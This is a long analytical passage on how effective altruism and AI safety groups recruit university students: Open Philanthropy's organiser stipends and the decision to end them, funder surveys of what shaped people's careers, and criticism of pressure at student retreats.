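Rosenfeld named Sam Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna among the donors who had pledged billions. According to Fortune (2025), the movement's influence grew rapidly while Bankman-Fried's money was available. His company also influenced the movement's culture in this period. Rosenfeld's last example, chosen as the one people would find hardest to accept, was a programme that brought members of the movement to visit the Bahamas, where the company had its headquarters.

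When FTX collapsed in November 2022, some of the money it had given away was at risk of being reclaimed. In a bankruptcy, those recovering money for creditors can demand the return of gifts the company made beforehand, which is called a clawback. An organisation that had already spent its grant on staff or events could end up owing the money. CEARCH left FTX out of its totals because the grants had worked more like loans.

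Most student organisers kept their pay, because it came from Open Philanthropy, whose fellowship continued to make grants until 2025, but they lost a possible second source of money. Open Philanthropy, EA Funds (which gets much of its money from Open Philanthropy) and one other funder supplied 82% of the funding that CEARCH counted, so an organiser whom Open Philanthropy turned down had few other funders to apply to. Groups also had to recruit under the name of a movement that newspapers now associated with Bankman-Fried.

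### What the fellowship paid

In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that the fellowship could pay an undergraduate leader as much as $80,000 a year, with another $14,500 towards health insurance. The group itself could get a budget of at most $100,000 for its expenses. The Anchorage Daily News reprinted the story as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023).

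These were maximums, and few students got close to them. An Open Philanthropy employee replied on the movement's forum that only someone who took a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city might get $80,000. Nearly all groups had budgets far below $100,000. One typical American group spent about $7,500, made up of $2,800 on food, $1,500 on books, $200 on digital services and $3,000 on its annual retreat. The employee accepted the Post's total of nearly half a billion dollars as a fair figure for eight years of AI spending, but said that less than 5% of it had gone to student activities such as groups and courses, which could still be almost $25 million.

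Before the changes of December 2024, Open Philanthropy gave these typical rates:

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, part-time | $21–27 an hour | £15–19 an hour |
| Others, part-time | $25–32 an hour | £18–23 an hour |
| Full-time organisers | $5,500–7,000 a month | £4,000–5,000 a month |

Full-time organisers in the United States also received $10,000 a year for health insurance, and work that needed technical expertise could pay up to 25% more. The monthly rates come to $66,000–84,000 a year, about twice CEA's default in 2018. But most grants went to people working 15 hours a week or less. An American undergraduate who organised for ten hours a week over 30 weeks would have earned between $6,300 and $8,100. Organisers could spend a tenth of their paid time learning about their group's subject, for example by reading machine-learning papers.

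The fellowship cost about $7.6 million between 2022 and 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship*. It supported groups at universities including Yale, Oxford and Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. The total was far less than the $117 million that CEARCH counted for 2023 alone. Ending the stipends could not have saved the funder much money, and the decision was based on how the pay affected the groups.

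### The decision to stop paying undergraduates

On 10 December 2024, *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024) announced that the funder would stop taking applications for undergraduate stipends, for every kind of group, after the end of the year. Open Philanthropy would still pay for food, retreats and other expenses at AI safety groups, and would still pay full-time organisers who were not students. A month later, Eli Rose added that graduate students could also still get stipends, because paying them is less unusual and their time is probably worth more.

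The funder had surveyed the organisers it paid. On average, they reported that the money made them more motivated and effective, and that they worked more hours. Some could not have organised without it. Rose described the effect as substantive but "not enormous". The organisers also reported that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves avoided mentioning the pay for fear of this reaction. Student groups in other fields rarely pay undergraduates for part-time organising.

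Rose called the decision difficult and far from obvious. He compared it to spending "weirdness points" wisely, since people will tolerate only so much strangeness at once. Organisers already had to explain unusual ideas about AI or altruism, he said, and it would be nice if they did not also have to defend their pay. He cited the post by Rosenfeld, who had since become his colleague, but noted that there was far less free spending by then.

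Organisers who received stipends reported both that the stipends were useful and that they caused bad reactions on campus. Because the organisers had a financial reason to defend the stipends, their reports of bad reactions are more credible. But they were guessing at what other students thought, and they could not ask the students who had walked away. Open Philanthropy could have learned more by paying organisers at some universities and not others, and then comparing how many students joined.

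### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka thought the funder was making its grants less effective in order to look frugal. If paying organisers achieves more per dollar, refusing to pay them wastes money. It also makes their job harder. Organisers who used to defend a stipend as cost-effective must now explain that their club teaches people to ignore appearances and follow the evidence, but that its funder made an exception. Habryka expected the movement to lose more respect this way in the long run, because people admire consistent principles.

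Zach Stein-Perlman replied that this was circular. Open Philanthropy would be betraying its principles only if it believed the change did less good overall, and it believed the change did more good once it had counted the effect on reputation. Habryka answered that such reasoning could excuse almost any misleading statement that led people to act better. The students the funder feared alienating were also the ones the club hoped to teach about cost-effectiveness, so it seemed a bad start to hide a sound decision from them because they might not understand it.

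Habryka has a point about candour, and Zabel had said something similar in 2022. But Open Philanthropy was open about its decision and published its reasons, including the evidence against it. A club can also honestly tell students that it has no paid student organisers.

Another commenter, David T, questioned whether the stipends had been cost-effective. Paid organisers may do more work than volunteers, but not enough more to justify the cost. And because their main job is to attract people to altruism, a stipend that puts those people off makes them worse at that job. The cost of each extra hour depends on how much organisers would do unpaid. Suppose a student would volunteer for eight hours a week and works twelve when a funder pays $24 an hour. The funder spends $288 a week to gain four hours, or $72 for each extra hour. If the student could not organise at all without the money, each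 extra hour would cost $24.

Habryka acknowledged that he was inferring the stipends' value. Open Philanthropy staff had told him that university groups were far better than most of its other grants, and he had seen no sign that they had changed their minds. However, they were judging groups as a whole, and even a very good group can be a poor reason to pay an organiser who would have run it anyway.

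### Students who need the money

Stipends often matter most to students who would otherwise need another job. One such organiser, Weronika, commented on the Centre for Effective Altruism's (2024) announcement of what it would take over. Weronika had no fees to pay and no student loan, but still expected to need a job to cover living costs, and could not have combined it with both studying and running a group. Weronika called a part-time grant from Open Philanthropy "a game changer", especially as the group had no other organiser, and feared that without such grants only well-off students would be able to lead groups.

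One reader guessed that few organisers had applied because of serious hardship. Another thought hardship was the wrong test, since paid work is normal for students who are not in crisis. This reader found surveys in which 56% of full-time undergraduates in the UK and 43% of full-time students in the United States had a job. The UK students with jobs worked an average of 14.5 hours a week. Students also commonly sit on unpaid committees, but the reader put that work at about two to five hours a week, usually shared among several people, whereas many of the organisers with stipends probably worked more than ten.

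A commenter called Jason was concerned about jobs after graduation. Running a group is a common way to build a CV for the movement's organisations, where competition for posts is fierce. If only students with family money can afford to do it, those organisations will miss some of the best candidates. Jason suggested keeping stipends for students with financial need and paying no more than the usual wage for a campus job. The funder could check by asking whether a student received need-based aid or was giving up a paid job to organise.

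This would have been better than ending undergraduate stipends. It would have paid for hours that organisers would otherwise have spent at another job, and "this replaces my job in the library" is easy to explain to a first-year. But it would also have meant more paperwork for a funder that was trying to stop making small, labour-intensive grants, and students ashamed of needing money might not have applied. CEA said it would investigate how many organisers depended on the money and consider whether to offer part-time pay itself, but it did not do so for the time being, partly because it lacked the staff.

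### Who pays now

Effective altruism groups at universities now apply to CEA for funding, which it also managed before 2022. CEA covers expenses such as snacks, banners and retreats, with set amounts for particular items, whereas Open Philanthropy let groups spend more freely. At the time of the handover, CEA was also paying two full-time university organisers.

CEA's older grants for city and national groups continue, but only for groups that already have one. In 2026 CEA began moving decisions about these grants to EA Funds, which had become part of CEA in summer 2025. The money still comes from Coefficient Giving. CEA has also wound down or handed over most of its other help for the groups' organisers, such as regular calls and a dedicated retreat, because it wants its staff to work on programmes that can grow. It admits that some organisers had asked for more support, and that the change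 may make good organisers harder to recruit and keep.

Open Philanthropy kept the AI safety groups until the summer of 2025, when it closed its university programme and passed most of them to Kairos. It said that organisers had benefited from more active support than it could give. Kairos wrote in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that groups would get about as much money as before. Organisers used to receive the money in their personal bank accounts. A group without its own legal entity now gets a payment card with a spending limit, which simplifies the organisers' taxes and makes the spending easier to track. Kairos had not yet decided how to pay graduate students.

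Coefficient Giving, the main funder of recruiting, continued to support it after undergraduate stipends ended. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal reports that its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, about twenty times the total cost of the organiser fellowship. Student groups received only part of that money. The team's largest grantees include MATS, CEA, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley.

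Spending on the wider field is growing even faster. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving is encouraging grantees to plan bigger budgets and pay higher salaries, and is preparing for many new donors. Rosenfeld is now deputy director of its work on catastrophic risks.

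## Two funder surveys of what changed people's careers

In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy asked people who worked on existential risk, or seemed likely to, what had led them to it. It had mostly picked respondents whose careers already looked valuable, which limits what their answers can show. Many named student groups, 80,000 Hours or effective altruism conferences, and recruiters still cite the answers as evidence that recruiting works.

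### Choosing whom to ask

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* presents the first survey, which he and Claire Zabel ran between September and November 2020 to help them decide on grants. The survey was by invitation only. Advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity suggested people who did longtermist work or were interested in it, and whose careers had come to look especially valuable since mid-2017. The rough test of value was whether an adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation if that were the only way to keep the person in the field.

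The survey took most people around three hours and paid $200. Of the 242 people invited, 217 (90%) completed it, so those who declined can't have distorted the results much. The choice of whom to invite matters far more, because advisers could only suggest people they knew, and some advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about.

*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 61% of respondents had studied at one of 15 top-ranked universities. For undergraduate degrees alone, the figure was 44%, compared with about 15% in the movement's open survey of 2019. Many respondents were still young and undecided, and Rose was unsure whether some would do any longtermist work. The sample therefore included people the funder expected a lot from, as well as people who had already achieved something.

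### Impact points and weights

Rose and Zabel measured influence in four ways:

- Top factors: respondents wrote down whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. They then chose up to four items from their own list.
- Mentions: the share of respondents who brought up a particular influence anywhere in those open answers.
- Impact points: respondents rated 34 organisations, pieces of writing, and groups or forums by how much each had helped or hindered them.
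- Top influences: respondents chose up to three of the 34 that had helped them most.

An answer of "slightly helped" earned 1 impact point, "helped" earned 3 and "helped a lot" earned 10. The matching answers for "hindered" earned −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could use each of the two strongest answers at most three times. If a respondent gave an item two ratings because it had helped in one way and hindered in another, the item received the average of the two.

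The funder also gave each respondent a weight, meant to represent the expected value of that person's career from a longtermist point of view. Someone with a weight of 20 counted as much as two people with a weight of 10. If respondent i has weight wᵢ and gives influence j a score of pᵢⱼ, then the weighted share of influence j is

Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢₖ

where the sum over k covers every influence, including any that respondents added themselves. The unweighted share sets every weight to 1.

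An invented example with three respondents and two influences shows how much the weights can matter:

| | Weight | Points for a student group | Points for a book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Chloe | 10 | 3 | −1 |
| Unweighted total | | 14 | 9 |
| Weighted total | | 230 | 990 |

The group earns 61% of the unweighted points but only 19% of the weighted ones, because the book helped the person whose career the funder values most. OpenAI, one of the 34 items, similarly scored much better with weights than without, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

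One adviser proposed weights for all 217 people without knowing all of them, and other advisers then suggested changes where they disagreed. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much larger. Rose called the weights guesses and thought some would change if the team repeated the exercise. People who had worked in the field longer tended to get higher weights because they had had more time to do something impressive. That probably favours whatever recruited people early, including the oldest student groups.

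### What the 2020 respondents credited

The best of the 34 items earned about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none earned more than 10% of the total. Rose had thought a larger gap plausible, with a few recruiting efforts more than a hundred times as influential as the rest. Organisations together earned 60–70% of the credit, pieces of writing 20–30%, and groups and discussion platforms 10–20%.

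Within the credit that went to groups, university groups did best. Respondents mentioned 66 groups, including city groups and a few on particular topics, and these are some of their shares of the impact points:

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at the 15 top-ranked universities | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

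Each row includes the one below it. Rose rounds the first row to 65–75% and the last to 40–55%. These are shares of the credit given to groups, which is a small part of the total credit. If groups and platforms received at most 20% of the total across the 34 items, university groups received at most about 15%, and those at the four famous universities at most about 11%.

The four universities' lead also has several possible explanations. Their groups may have been better run. They were also older than some groups elsewhere, which didn't start until 2016 or later, and the universities had many students the advisers were likely to notice. Rose inferred that there might be room for much more impact at places like Princeton and MIT. This is plausible, but a new group's keenest students might have discovered the ideas online anyway.

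Respondents' answers were rather different when they could name anything at all. They listed 867 top factors, and about 45–50% of these were clearly related to effective altruism or related communities. The others included a supportive family and a naturally open mind. Among the factors that Rose could assign to a particular organisation, person, work or platform, about 40% of the credit went to organisations and 30% to individuals who had given advice or made introductions. Writing got about 15%, and groups and platforms about 10%. A conversation with a friend from the student group could count for the friend or for the group, depending on how the respondent described it.

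The wording of the questions affected the ranking. In the weighted results from the open questions, local and student groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours. On the questions that supplied a list, they came fourth or seventh. Open Philanthropy rose from 13th or 15th on the open questions to first or second on the list. Respondents may have credited the funder with things it had paid for, or wanted to be polite to it, since Rose and Zabel could see who had written each response. The groups' high ranking is more believable because respondents thought of them without a reminder.

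Respondents first encountered these ideas at a median age of 20 and a mean age of about 21. On average, they said 16 would have been the best age. Many wished they had known about the ideas before choosing what to study. Rose thought this was some evidence for reaching people in high school, though he acknowledged that respondents might remember their younger selves as more receptive than they were.

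### The 2023 survey

The second survey had 329 respondents, and Bergal published some of its results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. They included staff of AI companies, people at research, policy and recruiting organisations, and promising people early in their careers. One question asked them to name the four most important influences on their current career path, without giving them a list. Some of the answers were:

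| Influence | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global or EAGx | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| MATS, under its earlier name SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |

These percentages overlap, because a respondent who named a university group, 80,000 Hours and EA Global counts in each of the first three rows. Those rows (25%, 20% and 12%) sum to 57%, but the number of people who named at least one of the three could be as low as 82, if the 20% and the 12% all fall within the 25%, or as high as 186, if nobody named more than one. The 2020 shares of impact points can be added, because they divide a fixed total.

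Bergal also reports that 60% of respondents, about 197 people, named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Each person counts once, however many funded programmes they named, so someone who named one alongside a parent, a physics teacher and a novel counts in full. The figure therefore does not measure how many of these careers the programmes caused, or how much they contributed to any one career.

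MATS scored low because the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when the programme had barely begun. For the same reason, Bergal warns against treating the table as a current ranking. Before 2023, many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, whereas newcomers now often discover AI safety directly.

80,000 Hours has since used the result to argue for more recruiting. Under the heading "Fieldbuilding works", it says that over 60% of several hundred people in the field cited a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in choosing their path. That is close to what Bergal reports, but it leaves out that the funder found some respondents through organisations that do this recruiting. 80,000 Hours was also the second most common answer in the survey, so it is citing evidence in its own favour.

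A bigger difficulty is that the survey sampled people already in these careers and asked what had influenced them. To decide whether to start a student group, a funder needs to know what share of members go on to such careers because of the group. The survey would have produced the same 25% whether the 82 people who named a university group came from 5,000 student members (1.6%) or 50,000 (0.16%).

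### Catherine Brewer's route through Oxford

Bergal could not publish the survey's free-text answers, but two of the nine testimonials in the post show that a single answer such as "university group" can cover many steps. Anthropic's model Claude summarised most of the testimonials, and Bergal added each person's own view of what had mattered most.

Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, found 80,000 Hours before university by searching online for careers advice, and then read *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's book on effective altruism. At Oxford, Brewer went to the effective altruism group's events and helped run some of its programmes. Several friends from the group were interested in AI safety, and arguing with them got Brewer interested too.

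Someone from the group then told Brewer to apply for a fellowship now called ERA, where participants spent the summer thinking about AI safety together. Brewer's second fellowship was at GovAI, which researches AI governance. Brewer found it even more useful because it offered more contacts and more time to form independent views. Near graduation, Brewer applied to Open Philanthropy.

Brewer guessed that without the people at Oxford, taking AI safety seriously would have been delayed "by like six months or something". That alone is a modest effect on a whole career, but the same people also led Brewer to the first fellowship, which may have made the second one and the job more likely. Brewer was already looking for an effective career before arriving, and might well have found another way into AI safety without the group.

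### Gabriel Wu's route through Harvard

Gabriel Wu received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk, when he started at Harvard. Harvard had no formal AI safety group yet, but he joined a group of seven to ten people who met each week in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He then went to a long workshop in Orinda, California. The following winter he attended REMIX, a bootcamp on what happens inside neural networks, where he got to know people connected with Constellation. He applied to the AI safety organisation Redwood Research for an internship the next summer.

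By then Harvard had a group called the AI Safety Team, and Wu became its director after the older students graduated. He also worked with the Alignment Research Center, another safety organisation. When he applied to AI companies, several people persuaded him to join OpenAI, where he now works on alignment.

Wu gave much of the credit to students in the group, who "made sure to bump me to apply to things", and thought this had made him much more likely to attend REMIX. He can point to a specific application he might not have made, but he doesn't say what he would have done instead. He had read *The Precipice* and spent his evenings discussing it, so he was already quite likely to look for work on AI.

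The main effect on Brewer may have been speed, but Neel Nanda might otherwise have entered a different industry. Nanda, who now does research at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street. A call with 80,000 Hours had given Nanda the idea of gathering information about AI safety without waiting to be certain, and after university Nanda tried three internships in a row. Luck also played a part, because the pandemic had made a master's degree unattractive.

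### Missing people and generous credit

Rose acknowledges that his survey is mostly about success stories. It includes very few people who started towards longtermist work and gave up, or who might have started if their first contact had gone better. A student who left a group in disgust after two meetings would almost never have received an invitation. This probably partly explains why negative answers were so rare, making up less than 10% of the points for all but a few of the 34 items.

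Some respondents did say that an influence had partly put them off. They reported negative feelings and effects more often for items linked to the rationalist community, an overlapping movement interested in clear thinking and AI risk, though they also said some of these items had done a lot of good on balance. Since people who stayed had such mixed experiences, similar experiences probably led at least a few others to leave.

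The way respondents were selected can also inflate positive answers. Bergal says the 2023 team found them in an ad hoc way, partly through recruiting organisations. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 329 respondents came from such organisations and that 95 of those named a funded programme. Then only 102 of the other 229, or 45%, named one. Bergal's team tries to correct for such effects when it uses the data itself, but the published 60% is uncorrected.

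The choice of sample can greatly affect the results. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, 61% said that 80,000 Hours had influenced their career more than any other resource from the movement, and 7% said this of CEA. The 61% figure doesn't represent the whole field, and the question was also different from the one in the funder's survey.

The funder also had a stake in the answers. It chose the respondents, judged the value of their careers and asked them about programmes it had paid for. Many respondents worked at organisations that depended on its grants or might apply for one. Rose and Zabel encouraged criticism, including criticism based only on a gut feeling, and they had reason to want accurate answers because they used them to decide where to give money. But respondents who wanted to be kind may still have answered too favourably.

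Some respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Their answers are still useful, because students can learn management and become committed to the subject by organising a group. Kidd, of MATS, ranked his university group as the most important influence on his path, partly because of the experience of running it. But organisers are often already keen on the subject before the group exists, so the group may be a result of their interest rather than its cause.

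Even honest respondents had to remember events from years earlier and imagine what would have happened without them. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% contradicted themselves within the same survey, naming one organisation or group among their top factors and then preferring a different one when they saw the list. People who correctly identify what changed their minds can still be wrong about whether something else would soon have done the same.

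### Which jobs count as success

In these surveys, a career "with impact" was one that the funder and its advisers expected to do a lot of good. In 2020 this mostly meant work on AI, biosecurity, or the growth of effective altruism and similar communities. The word "expected" matters, since nobody had measured whether a respondent had made a catastrophe less likely. (CEA's count of people in high-impact jobs also depends on CEA's view of which jobs deserve the name.)

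The most disputed jobs are those at companies that build advanced AI. Both surveys included people who worked at these companies. Two of Bergal's nine examples, Wu and Nanda, work at them now, and two others work for Coefficient Giving itself. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) answers "it's complicated", but says that some jobs in safety research, security and company policy are among the best anywhere for reducing the risk. Staff in these jobs can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders, and can influence how a company releases its systems.

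According to 80,000 Hours, most other jobs at these companies mainly help them build powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe. Even a safety technique can do this. Training models on human feedback made them easier to control but also more useful, which arguably sped up the industry. High pay can make it hard to leave, and colleagues may gradually persuade a worried newcomer to worry less.

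A common defence is that someone else would take the job anyway. 80,000 Hours considers this argument weak because a company usually offers a job to the candidate who will do it best, and would get less done without that person. The reasoning that credits a safety hire for being better than the runner-up also applies to an engineer who makes models more powerful.

Some opponents reject the safety jobs too. They argue that companies under commercial pressure will use whatever research makes their products better, and will point to their safety teams as a reason to keep building. In the discussion of Bergal's post, one commenter hoped that recent recruiting would not produce many more employees for the labs, and called this "a plus not a minus". Others think working at a company for a time can be valuable for what people do afterwards. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page for people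 at these companies, mentions Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute.

This disagreement could change the results greatly. Suppose ten respondents each said that a student group "helped", which is worth 3 points. Eight work at safety charities and have a weight of 10 each, and two work at an AI company and have a weight of 40 each. The group gets 8 × 10 × 3 = 240 points from the first eight and 2 × 40 × 3 = 240 from the other two. A reader who thinks the company jobs are as harmful as the funder thinks they are beneficial would subtract the second 240 instead of adding it, which reduces the group's total from 480 to zero. Without a breakdown of the answers by employer, nobody outside the funder can redo this calculation for the real groups.

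### The open survey of the movement

Another survey from 2020 was open to anyone in effective altruism, and about ten times as many people took it. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* asked respondents to pick up to three things from a list that had most influenced their ability to do good. The most common answers were:

| Influence | Share |
|---|---|
| Personal contact with people in the movement | 38.7% |
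| 80,000 Hours website | 37.1% |
| GiveWell | 32.1% |
| Local and student groups | 25.6% |
| Books | 21.5% |
| 80,000 Hours podcast | 20.6% |

The figure for groups is almost the same as the 25% in the funder's 2023 survey, largely by coincidence. Only one of the two questions gave respondents a list, and the open survey counted city groups as well as university ones. The open survey also covered the whole movement, including people who mainly donate, which helps explain why so many respondents named GiveWell. More engaged respondents were more likely to name groups, conferences and personal contacts, and less likely to name GiveWell. The funder's 2020 respondents were much more engaged than average.

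The open survey also asked what had had a negative effect on people's involvement. More than half (57.5%) chose none of the options. The most common choices were personal contacts (13.2%) and 80,000 Hours (9.6%). These had also helped the most people, and they probably topped both lists because so many people had encountered them. When asked what they disliked about the movement, respondents most often mentioned elitism, a lack of diversity and its choice of priorities.

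This survey was open to anyone, so it depends less on one funder's judgement, but people who have left a movement rarely fill in its questionnaires. Rethink Priorities warns that this may make the influences on staying involved look better than they were. It adds that people avoid activities they expect to dislike, so others might not like an activity even if those who chose it did.

The two surveys also covered people who had encountered effective altruism at different times. In the section of Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* on how people join, 15.2% of those who got involved that year had first heard of effective altruism from a podcast, compared with only about 2% of the funder's respondents. The funder's respondents had typically encountered the ideas around 2015 and took some years to become known to the advisers. A funder that relies on what such people remember will always learn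 late about new ways of reaching newcomers.

### How much credit survives

Despite these problems, the answers would be hard to explain if the programmes had changed nobody's path. In 2023, 82 people named a university group without being shown a list, when they could have named a parent, a teacher or a book. Even if nine out of ten of them were wrong and would have had much the same career anyway, that would leave about eight changed careers, from one survey that reached only part of the field. Those eight could be worth a good deal of money to a funder that believes these careers are unusually valuable.

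Rose did not adjust his ranking for the size or cost of each programme, so a book that earned half as many points as a large organisation may have been a far better use of funds. A student group run by volunteers may have cost almost nothing.

The surveys also make it unlikely that one programme accounts for most career changes. Brewer needed a website, a book, a circle of friends and two fellowships, and the even spread of points in 2020 suggests that such mixed routes are common. A funder could reasonably conclude that it should support several kinds of programme and give more attention to personal encouragement, which has a small place in most budgets.

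It is harder to say what a group founded today would achieve. Most of the influences in the first survey date from 2015 to 2018, and most of those in the second from 2020 to 2022. Since then FTX has collapsed, most undergraduate organisers have lost their stipends, and students now hear about AI everywhere. A first-year worried about AI in 2026 has far more ways to find the field than Wu did when he joined a handful of people in a dining hall.

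## Columbia and the complaint of high-pressure recruitment

The funder's surveys reached very few people who had turned away from effective altruism. In the summer of 2023, a former president of Columbia University's group, whom commenters call Dave, explained why he was leaving. His post, *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, accuses student groups of encouraging poor reasoning, running retreats that can manipulate people, and paying organisers in ways that may do harm. In the long discussion that followed, some organisers described similar experiences, while others said the criticisms did not match their experience at all.

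### From newcomer to president

As a first-year student, Dave heard a rumour that the club was a cult. It intrigued him because a friend was taking the introductory fellowship and told him each week what he had learned. Dave took the course that spring and loved it. He had found people who wanted to improve the world, at a college where he thought most students were selling out. When he asked how to get more involved, the organisers told him about EA Global in San Francisco and a retreat for longtermist community builders. He went to both on an expenses-paid trip three months after he first got involved.

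He had about thirty one-on-ones at the conference and felt welcome. At the retreat he felt lost, and mostly nodded while people discussed ideas he knew nothing about. He knew he shouldn't change his mind too quickly, but almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home calling himself a longtermist who put AI safety first. Some months later he concluded that he "got duped" after rereading several criticisms of the movement, including a 2022 essay known as "Bad Omens".

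By then he was president, and he regrets two things he did in that role. In the last week of a fellowship he led, he asked five students which problem was most pressing. Two said global health, one said climate change and two said AI safety. He urged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. He also ran a retreat for newcomers from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and Pennsylvania. The atmosphere was good, but he felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced anyone to take effective altruism seriously.

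### Rewards for agreeing

Every highly engaged member Dave knew had settled on AI safety, apart from a few who had arrived already committed to animals or with a strong background in biology. He doubted that many had compared causes carefully. He accepted that everyone has to rely on other people's judgement to some extent, but he worried that the community praised comparing causes while few of its members did it.

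He describes two ways this happens, reward and selection. When Dave said he cared about AI safety, people approved and nobody asked why, but when he later said he might not be a longtermist, he had to explain himself. Selection happens because students who doubt the material in the weeks on extinction and AI may decide the club is not for them. Those who stay become the next facilitators, and each new intake meets a more uniform group.

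Dave suspects that he overestimates how much facilitators influence students, and that the people who become most involved usually had a similar outlook already. If so, Columbia's group manipulated fewer people than he feared and changed fewer careers than a recruiter would hope.

Some of Dave's evidence is weak. One commenter pointed out that two students out of five is hardly groupthink, and suggested asking whether they could explain their reasons in their own words. Dave also thought something had probably gone wrong if a student with no background in AI finished the course putting AI safety first. Another commenter asked whether people also need a background in climate science to worry most about climate change. Dave's own conduct is better evidence, because he gave his time to the students who had reached one particular conclusion, and as president he could decide who heard about the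 next opportunity.

Several people had the opposite experience with senior members, who pressed them to defend their concern about AI and were unimpressed by sloppy agreement. One commenter thought both accounts were true, because student organisers accept casual agreement more readily than experienced researchers do. Another had met a new member of a student group who said they "should" believe AI safety was the top cause but, when asked what they actually thought, said mental health.

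William MacAskill replied that he too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He could see how local groups might make this worse, because an organiser who wants the group to succeed can easily count new AI safety researchers, but not people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

### How a weekend changes a mind

According to CEA's guide for groups, retreats bring members together for two or more days, typically outside the city. Many are modest in cost or size. In a comment on *Against (most) community retreats (FBB #12)*, the organiser of a 65-person retreat in France in 2025 put the cost at €156 per person, including the organiser's own time. The student retreat in *Reflections on the EA Bath Retreat 2026* had nine people who all knew each other, and its organiser would have liked more varied opinions.

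Dave's complaint is about retreats where newcomers meet confident strangers. In an unfamiliar place, people want to fit in, so disagreeing feels risky. They hear claims on subjects they know little about, and the schedule leaves no time to look up the counterarguments. They can read more when they get home, but by then they half believe the claims and have to argue themselves out of them.

Repeated endorsements can shift a student's belief without any new argument. Suppose a student thinks there is a 5% chance that AI safety is the most important cause, or odds of 1 to 19, and treats each confident endorsement as evidence that doubles the odds. If ten people reached that view independently, their endorsements raise the odds to 1,024 to 19, or about 98%. If all ten got it from the same reading list, their agreement counts for little more than one endorsement, and the student should end up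 at 2 to 19, or about 10%. Their agreement counts for even less if the organisers invited them because they already held that view.

Organisers often do choose such people. A 2022 forum post urging student groups to run more retreats recommended including many people who were already "on board", at least a few of them charismatic. *Midwest EA's Next Steps Retreat Post-Mortem* describes a team that aimed for an even split between applicants and highly engaged members, on the advice of experienced organisers. The 2022 post includes a guess that the typical attendee becomes slightly more interested, while 5–10% make a major change in their priorities. At a retreat for thirty, that is two or three people. This is an excellent result for a recruiter, but it is worrying if those people changed their priorities because of the retreat's schedule.

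McCurdy, who then led CEA's work with university groups, rejected Dave's claim that retreats work mainly by switching off people's defences. McCurdy wrote that students rarely have time to consider whether a big idea should change what they do, and that a retreat gives them that time and lets them meet people who have acted on such an idea. Another commenter defended some pressure, arguing that many people need a push to move from doing normal things to taking ideas seriously, and are often grateful afterwards. That gratitude is weak evidence, because people who have rearranged their careers have a motive to be glad they did, whether or not the argument that persuaded them was sound.

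A third commenter had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques. Its workshops deliberately used the same intensity to make people open to new ideas. Many of the staff were convinced that existential risk had to be reduced, but the commenter never heard them discuss how participants should apply the techniques to AI safety. The commenter became much less keen on continuing university recruitment in its existing form after learning that student retreats used such an atmosphere to promote one cause.

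### The Global Challenges Project

Dave sent his most promising fellows to events that included the Global Challenges Project's workshops. An early workshop ran for three days in Berkeley over the Thanksgiving break. The Global Challenges Project advertised it to students interested in effective altruism as a chance to think seriously about existential risk from AI and biotechnology. It was free, and help with travel was available.

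The format changed little after that. For 2025, the project announced six workshops in Boston, Oxford and Berkeley, with a $35 fee that covered meals and a bed. Students over 18 would hear overviews of AI safety and biosecurity, meet professionals and get career guidance. Global Challenges Project's *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop* gives the usual attendance as 20 to 35.

Open Philanthropy gave the project $441,000 for student workshops, in addition to earlier support in March 2023. If that sum paid for six workshops of the usual size, it came to between $2,100 and $3,700 per student. That is far more than a weekend of conversation in France costs, so the funder was presumably hoping that a few students would change careers.

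According to the announcement, the project welcomes students who are unsure how high a priority these risks are, and the workshop will help them work out where they stand. Everyone gets reading beforehand, so nobody should first meet the main arguments in a room full of people who accept them. But the programme covers two risks and the careers that address them, so a student who decides that malaria matters more will get little help there with what to do next.

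Wyatt Smith, a student at Williams College, went with three others from the college's group. In *Apply for Global Challenges Project's fall workshop in Boston by Sep 8*, Smith praises the conversations, the vegan food, and four experts who presented their research and then stayed for hours to talk. Smith also jokes that the deadline falls too early in the term for the club to give students the "hard sell" in person. Smith was a happy participant recruiting the next group, so readers can learn little from this account about anyone who went home uneasy.

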